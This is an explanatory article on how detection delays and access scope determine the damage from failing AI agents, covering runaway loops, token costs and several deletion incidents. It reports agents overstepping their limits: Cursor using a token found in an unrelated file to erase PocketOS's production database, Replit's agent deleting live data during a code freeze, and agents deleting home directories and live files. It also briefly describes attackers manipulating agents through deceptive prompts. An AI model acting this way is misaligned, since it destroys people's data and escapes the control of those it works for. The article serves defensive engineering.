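# Detection latency and blast radius in runaway AI agent failures

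## What detection latency and blast radius are, and how they combine

Detection latency and blast radius help predict how much damage an AI agent does when it goes wrong. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, carries it out through software, reads the result and chooses again. Detection latency is the time from the agent's first harmful action to the first alert or observation that flags it. Blast radius is the most the agent could damage with the access it has, whether or not it does. Engineers who run large computer systems have long applied both ideas to outages and intrusions. The ideas also apply to agents because an agent, like a faulty script, keeps going until something stops it.

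A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake is already a change to someone's files, money or messages. According to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), the share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### How an agent acts

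OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop that Codex, the company's programming agent, follows. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same loop as common to all AI agents. A program around the model, called the harness, builds the user's request into a prompt, the text that the model reads. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is one action that the agent takes through software, such as running a command, sending a message or deleting a file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

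One request can set off many of these rounds. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message, such as a note that the new file is ready, and control returns to the user. OpenAI points out that a software agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. So the user sees the request and the final message, and whatever the agent did in between has already happened by the time that message appears.

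Most tool calls that matter need access to another system. The agent gets access by presenting a credential, which is a password, key or token that opens a database, a mail account or a bank account. A credential's permission scope is the list of what it allows. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a system for containing faults among cooperating agents, represents each permission as a kind of action (write a file, send a web request, command a device) paired with a named target. A database that accepts a valid credential will carry out the command whether a person or an agent sent it.

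Suppose a company uses an agent to fix badly formatted addresses in its customer database and gives it a credential that can change all 60,000 records. Even if only 2,000 records need fixing, the blast radius is 60,000 records, because the credential allows the agent to change any of them. Access to the other 58,000 is excess permission, meaning access beyond what the task needs.

### Measuring the blast radius

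Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, measure blast radius by the records, accounts, systems or dollars an action can reach. They borrow a cautious practice from banking, where a lender counts the credit a customer has drawn and some of the credit still available. They likewise include dormant permissions and routes by which an agent could gain higher privileges, because an attacker may activate them. On this view, an agent that can read a file containing an administrator's password can reach everything the administrator can.

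*Bounded Agents* turns the idea into a formal definition for systems in which one agent hands work to another. In *Bounded Agents* (2026) each resource carries a number between 0 and 1 for its share of the possible damage, and each agent has a damage budget that shrinks as it acts. An agent's maximal blast radius is then the set of resources that meet two conditions:

- the agent's permissions reach the resource;
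- the resource's number is no larger than the budget ceiling minus the budget already consumed.

An agent with a budget ceiling of 0.5 that has already used 0.3 cannot access a resource rated 0.4, even though its credential would allow it. A parent agent can pass on only permissions and budget that it has itself, so a sub-agent's blast radius never exceeds its parent's. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent is limited to that sub-agent's permissions and remaining budget. The proof is short, but the guarantee depends on people rating the resources sensibly and on the infrastructure updating the budget before each action executes.

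Builders usually set such limits in layers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists a sandbox (a closed-off environment in which the agent's programs run), isolated files, network restrictions, rate limits and budget caps, one inside another. It also notes that tighter containment prevents the agent from doing some useful things. The paper classes rate limits as a control on blast radius, which is slightly off under the definition used here. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent may take in a given time, so it slows the damage but leaves the blast radius unchanged. A spending cap, which limits the total money or tokens a run may use, does shrink the blast radius where money is at risk.

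### The three delays

How much of its blast radius an agent damages depends on how long it keeps doing harm. This exposure time is the sum of three delays. Detection latency runs from the first harmful action to the first alert or observation. Decision time runs from that alert or observation to the decision to stop the agent. Stopping time runs from that decision to the agent's last harmful action.

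Detection takes time partly because agents often fail to notice their own mistakes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports trials in which agents caught about nine in ten tool faults that came with an error message but missed 41% of those that came without one. People can also be slow to notice failures. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

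Detection time is easily confused with decision time. If an alert goes off at 2 a.m. and someone reads it at 8 a.m., those six hours count as decision time. A team can therefore report very low detection latency and still lose everything the agent could reach.

Stopping the agent can also take up most of the delay. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, begin to delete her Gmail inbox in bulk. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they didn't work, and the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and killed the process.

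That case is one of 695 publicly documented incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted by what went wrong between people and the system. Three of their categories line up roughly with the three delays:

| What went wrong | All incidents | Incidents where the agent took the lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but there was no useful window to act | 60 | 54 |
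| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed | 42 | 17 |

The match is loosest in the middle row, where people had no time to make a decision. An incident can appear in more than one row. The collection includes only publicly reported failures, so the counts show that each kind of failure happens but cannot be used to rank the delays by importance.

An alert does not stop the damage by itself. Zhan and colleagues measured what happens after an alert in a smart-home service where an AI assistant controlled a desk lamp. They planted a corrupted entry in a schedule, let the assistant read it, and raised the alert 15 seconds after the assistant had begun to serve requests. In the typical run, the service had already carried out 7 faulty lamp commands by then. Another 13 could still be prevented, the first of them due 7.6 seconds after the alert. When nothing acted on the alert,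 all 13 went through.

Preventing all 13 would have meant deciding and stopping within those 7.6 seconds. In the main runs, the stop command alone took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile for the busiest site. The researchers chose when the alert came, so the experiment measures the period after an alert, not how quickly a real monitor would raise one.

### The loss formula

Reach and time combine in a short formula:

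loss = the smaller of B and (h × r × T)

Here B is the blast radius, h the harm per action, r the number of actions per second and T the exposure time in seconds.

In the customer database example, the agent misreads the address format and starts overwriting good addresses with bad ones. Each tool call changes 50 records and the agent makes one call every five seconds, so it corrupts 10 records a second. An alert arrives after 5 minutes. The person on duty needs 20 more minutes to investigate and decide what to do, and shutting the agent down takes another 5. The exposure time is therefore 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, and the agent corrupts 18,000 of the 60,000 records within its reach.

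Halving the detection latency would save two and a half minutes, or 1,500 records, while halving the decision time would save ten minutes, or 6,000 records. Each minute saved from either delay spares 600 records, so it makes sense to look at the longest delay first. A better monitor might still be worth buying if it were cheap, but one that raises alerts on weaker evidence also raises more false alerts.

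Cutting the credential's reach from 60,000 records to 20,000 would have saved nothing in this case, since the agent stopped at 18,000. But if the alert had sat unread overnight and the exposure time had been eight hours, the agent would have had time to corrupt 288,000 records at 10 a second, so all 60,000 would have been lost. The narrower credential would then have saved 40,000 of them.

The changeover comes at B ÷ (h × r), here 6,000 seconds or 100 minutes. If the response comes before then, making it quicker reduces the loss. If it comes well after, making it a few minutes quicker has no effect, and only a smaller blast radius reduces the loss. A faster agent reaches the changeover sooner. At 1,000 records a second it comes after one minute, so an alert at five minutes comes after the full loss has occurred.

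The formula assumes that a failure has already begun. Nagaraj and Lee also account for the chance of one occurring, estimating expected harm as the product of three factors: the probability of a harmful action, its severity and the blast radius. If each step has a small chance p of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, that is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Letting an agent run longer between reviews therefore makes a failure more likely and gives it more time to do damage.

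Their term for severity shows where detection enters:

severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability)

recoverability = chance of detecting the harm in time × chance of repairing it once detected

If nobody can repair the harm, recoverability is zero no matter how good the detection is. Nagaraj and Lee also warn against multiplying average values, because one attacker can make harmful actions more likely, suppress the logs and widen the agent's access at once. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the estimate from multiplying averages. The parameters are illustrative, so the useful finding is that this method underestimated the loss, rather than by how much.

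### Four shapes of damage

The 18,000-record example assumes that damage builds up at a constant rate. Damage from other failures develops differently, which changes the value of faster detection. The table keeps the same database and response (5, 20 and 5 minutes) and varies only how the damage develops over time. The starting size and doubling time in the compounding row, and the one-hour lag in the last row, are assumptions made for the arithmetic.

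| Course of the damage | Records lost at 30 minutes' exposure | With detection latency halved | With decision time halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All at once: one call deletes everything | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Steady: 10 records a second | 18,000 | 16,500 | 12,000 |
| Compounding: 100 records at the start, doubling every 5 minutes | 6,400 | about 4,500 | 1,600 |
| Delayed: 10 records a second, each harmed an hour after the action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

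When one call does all the damage, the harm per action equals the blast radius, and faster detection does not reduce it. The PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, came close to this. In another similar incident from Wang and colleagues' collection, a reconciliation agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. Limiting the harm requires acting before the call, either by reducing the blast radius or by adding an inline check, which must pass before the software carries out the action.

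The formula fits steady damage best. The inbox deletion is an example, since each lost email was a separate small harm and a stop that took effect a minute sooner would have saved some of them.

Compounding damage grows in proportion to what is already wrong, as when agents build on each other's faulty output. If it doubles every 5 minutes, it reaches 64 times its starting size after six doublings, or 30 minutes. Halving the decision time removes two of those doublings and cuts the loss by three quarters, compared with a third when damage grows steadily. At 30 minutes about a tenth of the 60,000 records are bad, and about 16 minutes later all of them are.

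Real cases rarely have a known doubling time. The closest case that Wang and colleagues describe involves Lovable, a service whose agent builds web applications from a description. The agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the build or publishing process caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications shipped with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records. The error spread by repetition, and no one has shown that it grew exponentially.

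The Lovable flaw is also an example of delayed damage, since a broken access check does no harm until somebody exploits it. When there is a delay between action and harm, even slow detection can prevent the whole loss. In the table's last row, the company would still lose nothing if the alert took 35 minutes instead of 5, provided that someone stopped the agent and cancelled the pending changes. But a monitor that watches for harm will find nothing during the delay. In another of Wang and colleagues' incidents, an attacker got into the dashboard of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it queue transfers. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, about $106,200, had left the wallet.

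### Where fast detection matters most

Monitoring every agent closely is expensive, so operators have to choose which ones to monitor closely. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, published a guide to that choice in September 2025, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The guide defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a human. According to the guide, the need for such monitoring depends on stakes, reversibility and affordances.

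Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for access to financial data, work that affects someone's health and changes to critical code, and low for summarising text and scheduling meetings. In the loss formula, stakes mostly correspond to the harm per action.

Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo an action. Partnership on AI counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. The loss formula doesn't account for repair, so it gives the same result for a loss of 18,000 records that may take an afternoon to repair as for an irreversible one, after which the company may lose its customers.

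Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks and chains its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions has wider affordances than one that follows a fixed workflow. Wider affordances tend to enlarge the blast radius. They also make failures subtler and more likely to cascade, so failures take longer to detect.

This guidance seems to conflict with Nagaraj and Lee on irreversible actions. Partnership on AI treats irreversibility as a reason for more real-time detection, while Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection cannot bring irreversible harm within an acceptable limit at any budget. But they assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, whereas Partnership on AI wants controls before actions as well as during and after them. The number of actions matters too. Fast detection helps most when an agent makes many irreversible deletions one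 after another, say 60,000 of them, because each deletion it prevents is a loss that could not have been repaired later. If a single irreversible action deletes all 60,000 records, an inline check is needed.

These categories fit individual agents only roughly. Scheduling counts as low-stakes work, but Wang and colleagues report an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what it could do in a booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent could not restore the person's place. The harm was small, but it affected someone who had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

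Srikumar, who led the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen argue that companies currently decide what to monitor by engineering budget and should decide by risk, monitoring most heavily the deployments that could do the most harm. They add that someone still has to review whatever the monitor flags, so better monitoring may not shorten decision time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes that the threshold for intervening should change during a run according to the importance of the task, the reversibility of the next action and the risk the session has already built up. This is only a research suggestion so far. It would be most useful when damage compounds, because a threshold that was sensible at the start of a run can be far too lax half an hour later.

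## Runaway loops: how repeated calls run up costs

In a runaway loop, one or more agents keep repeating calls with no condition to stop them. A single call may be harmless and cost a few cents, but the model provider charges for every call, and a tool call that opens a support ticket opens another each time it repeats. This resembles the steady damage described earlier, except that each call often costs more than the one before.

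An agent's run normally ends when the model writes an ordinary message, so whether it ends depends on the model's output. Developers can add a limit that applies whatever the model writes, such as a timeout or a maximum number of turns (passes through the loop). Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Do Not Stop* that the main frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, already offer such limits. Loops still run away when developers leave the limit out, set it wrongly or attach it to a part of the program that the repetition bypasses.

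### How a loop starts and why it does not end

Some loops start when a program rejects the model's output and calls the model again. Hou and colleagues found one in LiteRAG, an open-source project whose planner requests a plan from a model. If the code can't parse the plan, it discards the error and repeats the request. It also repeats the request if a later check rejects the plan. Nothing limits the number of attempts, so the loop ends only when the model returns an acceptable plan.

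NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant has a similar loop. When the model's reply is empty or malformed, the program adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until it gets a usable reply.

A tool error can have the same effect, even without code that triggers retries. In *SPOQ*, Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) describe a run of their system for dividing software projects among agents. One of 12 agents working in parallel had to install a package for on-screen notifications. It did not recognise that the package was already installed and ran the install command more than 100 times. It used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed, whereas Carbowitz and Kumar estimate that a typical task costs roughly $1.95. Extrapolating from this one case, they warn that ten or more agents failing this way could cost over $100 an hour.

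When two agents talk to each other, each message becomes the other agent's next input, so even an ordinary message may not end the run. If one agent reports that the work is finished and the other thanks it and offers more help, each polite reply can prompt another. The conversation stops only if a message meets a stop condition, such as an agreed closing word, or if the program reaches a maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 report from a user of CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, who attributed an infinite loop to the setting that lets agents delegate work.

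A parent agent can also start child agents, which can start more. If every agent starts three children, four generations bring the total to 121 agents (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). A limit of 20 turns per agent would still allow 2,420 turns in all. Shutting down the parent may also leave its children running.

So a limit has to cover whatever is repeating. In bisheng, another open-source project, the code that lets a model search the web has an exit command, but it ends only the inner loop, which works through the model's tool calls. The outer loop keeps calling the model for as long as the model requests tools. A developer who saw the exit command could easily assume the program was safe.

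### Why the cost outruns the number of turns

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. Because the harness resends the whole prompt at every turn, the user pays for the early turns many times over. If each turn adds c tokens, the first call sends c tokens, the second 2c and the nth nc. The total input over n turns is:

c + 2c + … + nc = c × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

If an agent adds 2,000 tokens per turn and resends the full history with each call, then at $2 per million input tokens, 50 turns use 2.55 million input tokens and cost about $5. Running ten times as many turns uses 250.5 million input tokens and costs about $500, nearly a hundred times as much.

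Two features of real systems reduce this. The first is caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on text it has already processed and charge less for it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives Anthropic's price for cached input as a tenth of the normal rate. The second is the context window, the most text a model can read at once, which Carbowitz and Kumar put at 200,000 tokens for Claude. At 2,000 tokens per turn, the history fills that window after 100 turns. The next call either fails or requires compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a summary.

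The table shows the input cost of the same loop under different conditions, excluding charges for the model's output and any fees for storing text in the cache. The compaction rows assume a 20,000-token summary and include the cost of reading the full history to write it.

| What each call sends | 50 turns | 500 turns |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the 2,000 new tokens | $0.20 | $2 |
| The whole history, with no context limit | $5.10 | $501 |
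| The whole history, with caching | $0.69 | $52 |
| The history, compacted at 200,000 tokens | $5.10 | $107 |
| The history, compacted and with caching | $0.69 | $13 |

Caching makes the loop much cheaper, but ten times as many turns still cost 75 times as much. Once the history fills the context window, the bill rises roughly in proportion to the number of turns, at about 23 cents a turn without caching. Reaching the $501 figure would require a window of a million tokens.

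Stopping early also saves more when each turn costs more than the last. If each turn takes 10 seconds, the uncached loop costs about $20 in its first 17 minutes. Stopping it after 8 minutes would keep the cost to $5, so halving the exposure time saves three quarters of the cost, rather than the half it would save if every turn cost the same. After the context window fills, the saving from halving the exposure time falls back toward half.

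Not every loop resends a growing history. Hou and colleagues flagged growing messages or program state in 19 of the 68 loops they confirmed. In NVIDIA's assistant, the history grows, but each retry adds only a five-word line. Most of the cost comes from resending the conversation from before the retries, so at first the bill rises almost in proportion to the number of retries.

Compaction can become part of a loop. If the summary leaves out the fact that a task is complete, the agent may start the task again, fill the window and trigger another summary. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes this happening after they asked for a fairly small change to a project. Codex announced its changes, compacted the history, announced them again and sometimes returned to issues it had already dealt with. The user says this lasted nine hours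 and used up their weekly allowance. Nobody has independently confirmed the account, but Khan documents a similar loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which cost one user $235 in four days. A second Claude Code report refers to at least ten others with the same pattern, all from August to December 2025.

Repeated compaction does not prove that an agent is in a loop, though. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington site that analyses records of coding sessions, found at least one compaction in 4.4% of 5,319 Claude Code sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions. The Codex sessions with any compaction averaged about four. An alarm that went off at the second compaction would therefore interrupt a lot of normal work.

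### Searching code for loops that could run away

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that reads a project's source code, without running it, to find infinite agentic loops (IALs). This is harder than looking for loop commands, because a framework can create a loop from settings. For example, a developer might register a tool in one file and connect two workflow steps in another, and only the framework's rules make the second step lead back to the first.

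The scan works in stages:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits, which is the same for all eight frameworks that it supports.
2. It links these into a graph and picks out every cycle, meaning a set of steps that can lead back to its own start.
3. It keeps the cycles that an agent can actually reach and that include costly calls or a growing history.
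4. It works out what decides whether each cycle continues and looks for a limit that covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5 in the main run, reviews the remaining code and removes cycles that are evidently harmless.

The researchers applied this to 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, containing about 33 million lines of Python. The first four stages left 340 candidates, and the language model cut these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers then checked each finding by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six did have a working limit, but it was hard to see, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

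| Pattern in the confirmed findings | Findings | Projects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Retries with no limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls with no limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations among agents with no turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops with no effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program with no limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

"Confirmed" here means that the reviewers found a loop in the code with no reliable limit, not that the loop ever ran away or that anyone lost money. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the share of agents that run away could be lower, because a project with a flawed loop may never receive the input that triggers it. It could also be higher, because the scan excludes loops that come from the model's choices and leave no sign in the code. The repeated installation that Carbowitz and Kumar describe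 was probably one of these.

The scan also missed seven loops that the researchers found when they checked alerts from two other methods. One of those methods, having Codex read each project, caught 50 of the 68 confirmed loops and raised 140 alerts. IAL-Scan's results varied because its language model did not always discard the same candidates, and three runs on one set of candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. The scan is useful for finding particular mistakes to fix, but a clean result doesn't prove that an agent will stop.

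### What users have reported losing

Khan's *Token Budgets* examines overspending that people have reported. Khan chose 21 open-source agent projects with at least 1,000 GitHub stars each. Each project also had either a setting for budgets or token limits, or a bug report whose title mentioned overspending. Khan then searched the projects' public issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept the 110 of 167 candidates that had enough evidence.

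Khan counts 63 of these as confirmed overruns, in which a user reported the excess cost and described reproducible symptoms. Of the other 47, which are supporting entries, 28 are cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are unclear.

Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. The other groups are problems with seeing the cost (22), growing context (13), growing storage (13), missing budget controls (12) and delegation to several agents (11). These counts cover all 110 entries, so the number of retry loops among the 63 confirmed overruns may differ. The boundaries between groups are also uncertain. When a second person sorted the entries independently, the agreement score was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.84 for the simpler question of whether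 an entry was a bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment.

The largest documented loss is about $2,150, which one user reported as unintended spending. It makes up most of the catalogue's dollar total, but it may not have come from a loop, since budgets can be overrun in other ways. Khan also writes that a single retry loop can run up thousands of dollars before an operator notices. That is plausible, since the uncached loop in the table above would cost around $2,000 a day, but the user's report is weak evidence for it.

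Some overruns happen in very few turns. In Mastra, another framework, a monitoring component sent a model up to 2 million tokens in a single call. At $2 per million tokens, such a call costs up to $4, so a limit on the number of turns would do little to contain the cost.

Khan does not estimate how common overruns are, because the search looked for projects and reports where they had already happened. As a partial check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects, chosen without budget keywords, and found likely cases in 12. Only one person classified those cases, and many of the classifications were based on a title and a first comment. Even a perfect count of reports would not give a rate, since nobody knows how many agent runs went without trouble. Public trackers also leave out closed products and companies that deal with a large bill privately.

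### How people notice a loop, and how late the bill arrives

In the cases with some record of discovery, people noticed late. The Codex user found the loop after it had run overnight and used up a weekly allowance. The $235 Claude Code loss built up over four days, though that is the period of spending, not a measured detection latency. Carbowitz and Kumar's agent had repeated its command over 100 times when someone stepped in. They have since set their system to halt an agent and call for a human after five identical commands, which would take less than a minute at 10 seconds a turn.

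An error message can reveal a loop sooner. Hou and colleagues cite a report of an agent in LangGraph, another framework, that kept looping until it hit the framework's limit on repeated steps. The error stopped the agent and alerted the user. Five of their 68 findings could use up the request quota of an outside service, which would then start refusing calls. 65 could tie up the model service, so the first sign might be other users complaining that it is slow or down. These effects are predicted from the code, not observed in real incidents.

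Developers can respond quickly once users report an overrun. Khan lists several bugs that maintainers fixed the same day and others that took one or two days. But each time, at least one user had already paid, and Khan found no overrun that anyone had prevented. This is partly because the catalogue relies on reports of excess cost, which a prevented overrun would rarely produce.

The operator's fastest source of cost information is the token count that a model provider returns with each response, which a program can add up as the agent runs. This count is not always reliable. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in the Pydantic AI framework. If a program cancels a response partway through, the final count may never arrive, even though the provider still charges for the tokens.

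Billing data is slower. Kelly, writing on the blog of Waxell, a software vendor, points out that Amazon Web Services (AWS) refreshes its billing data at intervals, so an alert based on that data comes after the spending. Kelly bases this on AWS's documented schedule, not on a measured incident. With a hypothetical eight-hour interval, and the 10-second turns and compacted history from above, a loop that began just after a refresh could spend about $650 before it appeared in the data, or about $77 with caching.

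In a post on controlling the cost of agent runs, Microsoft argues that a monthly budget cap cannot stop a runaway, because the cap acts on a total that is known only after the run has finished. This is true of a cap that relies on late billing data, but a provider that keeps a live count can refuse the next call as soon as the account reaches its limit. Khan considers provider-side limits stronger than limits in the user's own program, since a faulty program cannot bypass them. But they usually apply to a whole account or workspace. If a team has a monthly limit of $5,000 and one agent starts looping on the first day, that agent can spend the full $5,000, and the limit then blocks everybody else's agents too.

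## Excess permissions: how one action can do all the damage

Stopping a runaway loop early saves money because the damage grows with each call. But an agent with too much access may do all its damage in a single call, before even the fastest alert can help.

The usual precaution is least privilege, the rule that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. Applying this rule to an agent requires knowing what the agent can reach. It can use the access people deliberately grant it, such as a token (a string of characters that works like a password) for the database it is meant to clean. It can also use any other access it finds where it works, such as a token that a developer saved in a file months earlier. Both kinds of access add to the blast radius, but a list of the agent's permissions shows only the access people granted.

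### How an agent comes to hold too much access

An agent that runs on someone's computer usually inherits that person's account, so it can delete anything the person can. The developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a script to clear out the temporary files that other agents left behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested the script, which correctly recognised folders that it must not delete. But the clean-up step after the test reused the variable that held the name of a protected folder, and deleted Guillemot's home directory, 700 GB that included a week's work, although the task needed access only to temporary files.

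Agents also get excess permissions when test and live systems share resources. Developers try out changes in staging, a copy of the system, before making them in production, the live system that customers use. Mistakes in staging can harm production if part of staging is connected to it, but developers let agents work freely there because they assume that such mistakes are harmless.

A developer described such a case on Reddit in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he asked Claude Code to repair a set of programs for analysing stock-option data, working on copies and leaving the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. These pointed to the live files. While clearing out the old test folder, the agent followed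 the junctions and deleted the files there. It removed about 55,550 files in all. The job required deleting only about 7,300 of them, and the other 48,218 were live. The agent also destroyed the store where Git, a version-control program, keeps the contents of past versions, so Git could still list thousands of the lost files but not restore them.

Replit, an online service for building software with an agent, had a similar problem in July 2025. Its agent deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's chief executive responded by starting to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

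Both users had told the agent to leave the live data alone, and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Such instructions may make a mistake less likely, but they don't reduce the blast radius, because an agent that ignores or misreads them still has the same access.

A service may also issue a token that allows more than its owner realises, and people leave tokens in files that an agent can read. Both happened at PocketOS.

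### The PocketOS deletion

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the incident the next day, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account the following week.

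According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database on Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single delete command, which erased the production data in nine seconds.

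PocketOS also lost the backups it relied on, because Railway stored them on the same volume. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could restore himself was three months old.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms the main facts. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and Railway's system carried out the command as it would have for any program with a valid token. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but commands sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway already knew this could hurt customers. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (Railway, 2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that such deletions were immediate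 and permanent.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that there were tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both can be right, because these tokens limit where the holder can act, while Crane needed to limit what the holder can do, in this case to changing domains. Custom domains normally belong to live services, so his token probably had to work in production, and even a token for that environment alone might have been able to delete the database.

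Railway's account supports the sequence of events but not the agent's reason for the deletion, which is less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, which may not be the actual cause.

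Crane says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup. Customers had arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning and found that the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

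Railway also kept disaster backups at another site and used its backups to restore the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, which was about 30 to 60 hours after the deletion. Some press reports stop before this recovery. Techzine writes that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reports a partial restoration with large gaps.

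The restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact, so most of the delay came before anyone began it. The reason for that delay is unclear. In his post, Crane quotes a reply that Cooper sent soon after the deletion, but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

By Crane's account, nobody gave the agent this token, and nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete volumes, so a review of the access granted to the agent would have missed it. Many commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, blamed Crane for giving an agent destructive access to production. They have a better case on backups, since PocketOS could have kept a recent copy with another provider.

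### How the known cases compare

Some of these stories rest on little evidence. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* repeats the claim that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server shortly before the files vanished. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

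TV4 confirms the loss, but Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. That human error could have been giving an agent too much access, but TV4 has not released the details. Both sides agree that the backup failed and that the raw footage survived.

| Case | Time to do the damage | How people noticed | Time to recover | Evidence |
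|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 9 seconds | The founder found the data gone and told Railway within 10 minutes | About 30 to 60 hours | Founder and hosting company agree on the main facts |
| Stock-option files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | The agent told the user | No recovery reported | One Reddit post, since deleted |
| Guillemot's home directory, 2026 | Not reported | He noticed during the deletion and stopped it too late | Most data recovered, time not reported | The developer's account |
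| Replit, July 2025 | Not reported | The customer discovered it while working | Not reported | Customer's posts, and the chief executive's response |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Not reported | The production company found the edit missing | Months, by re-editing raw footage | Unnamed sources, and the broadcaster denies that AI was the cause |

Only two of the five cases have a reported duration for the damage, and one of those durations, 103 seconds, comes from a single post. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes the same deletion but relies on that post. News outlets also tend to cover the fastest and most complete losses. Nine seconds is therefore a well-supported example of how quickly an agent can cause this damage, but not a typical figure.

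Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* claims 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, so it benefits from a large number. Neither this count nor Khan's catalogue of overspending gives a failure rate without the number of agents in use, so the figure adds little here.

### Why narrower access works where monitoring cannot

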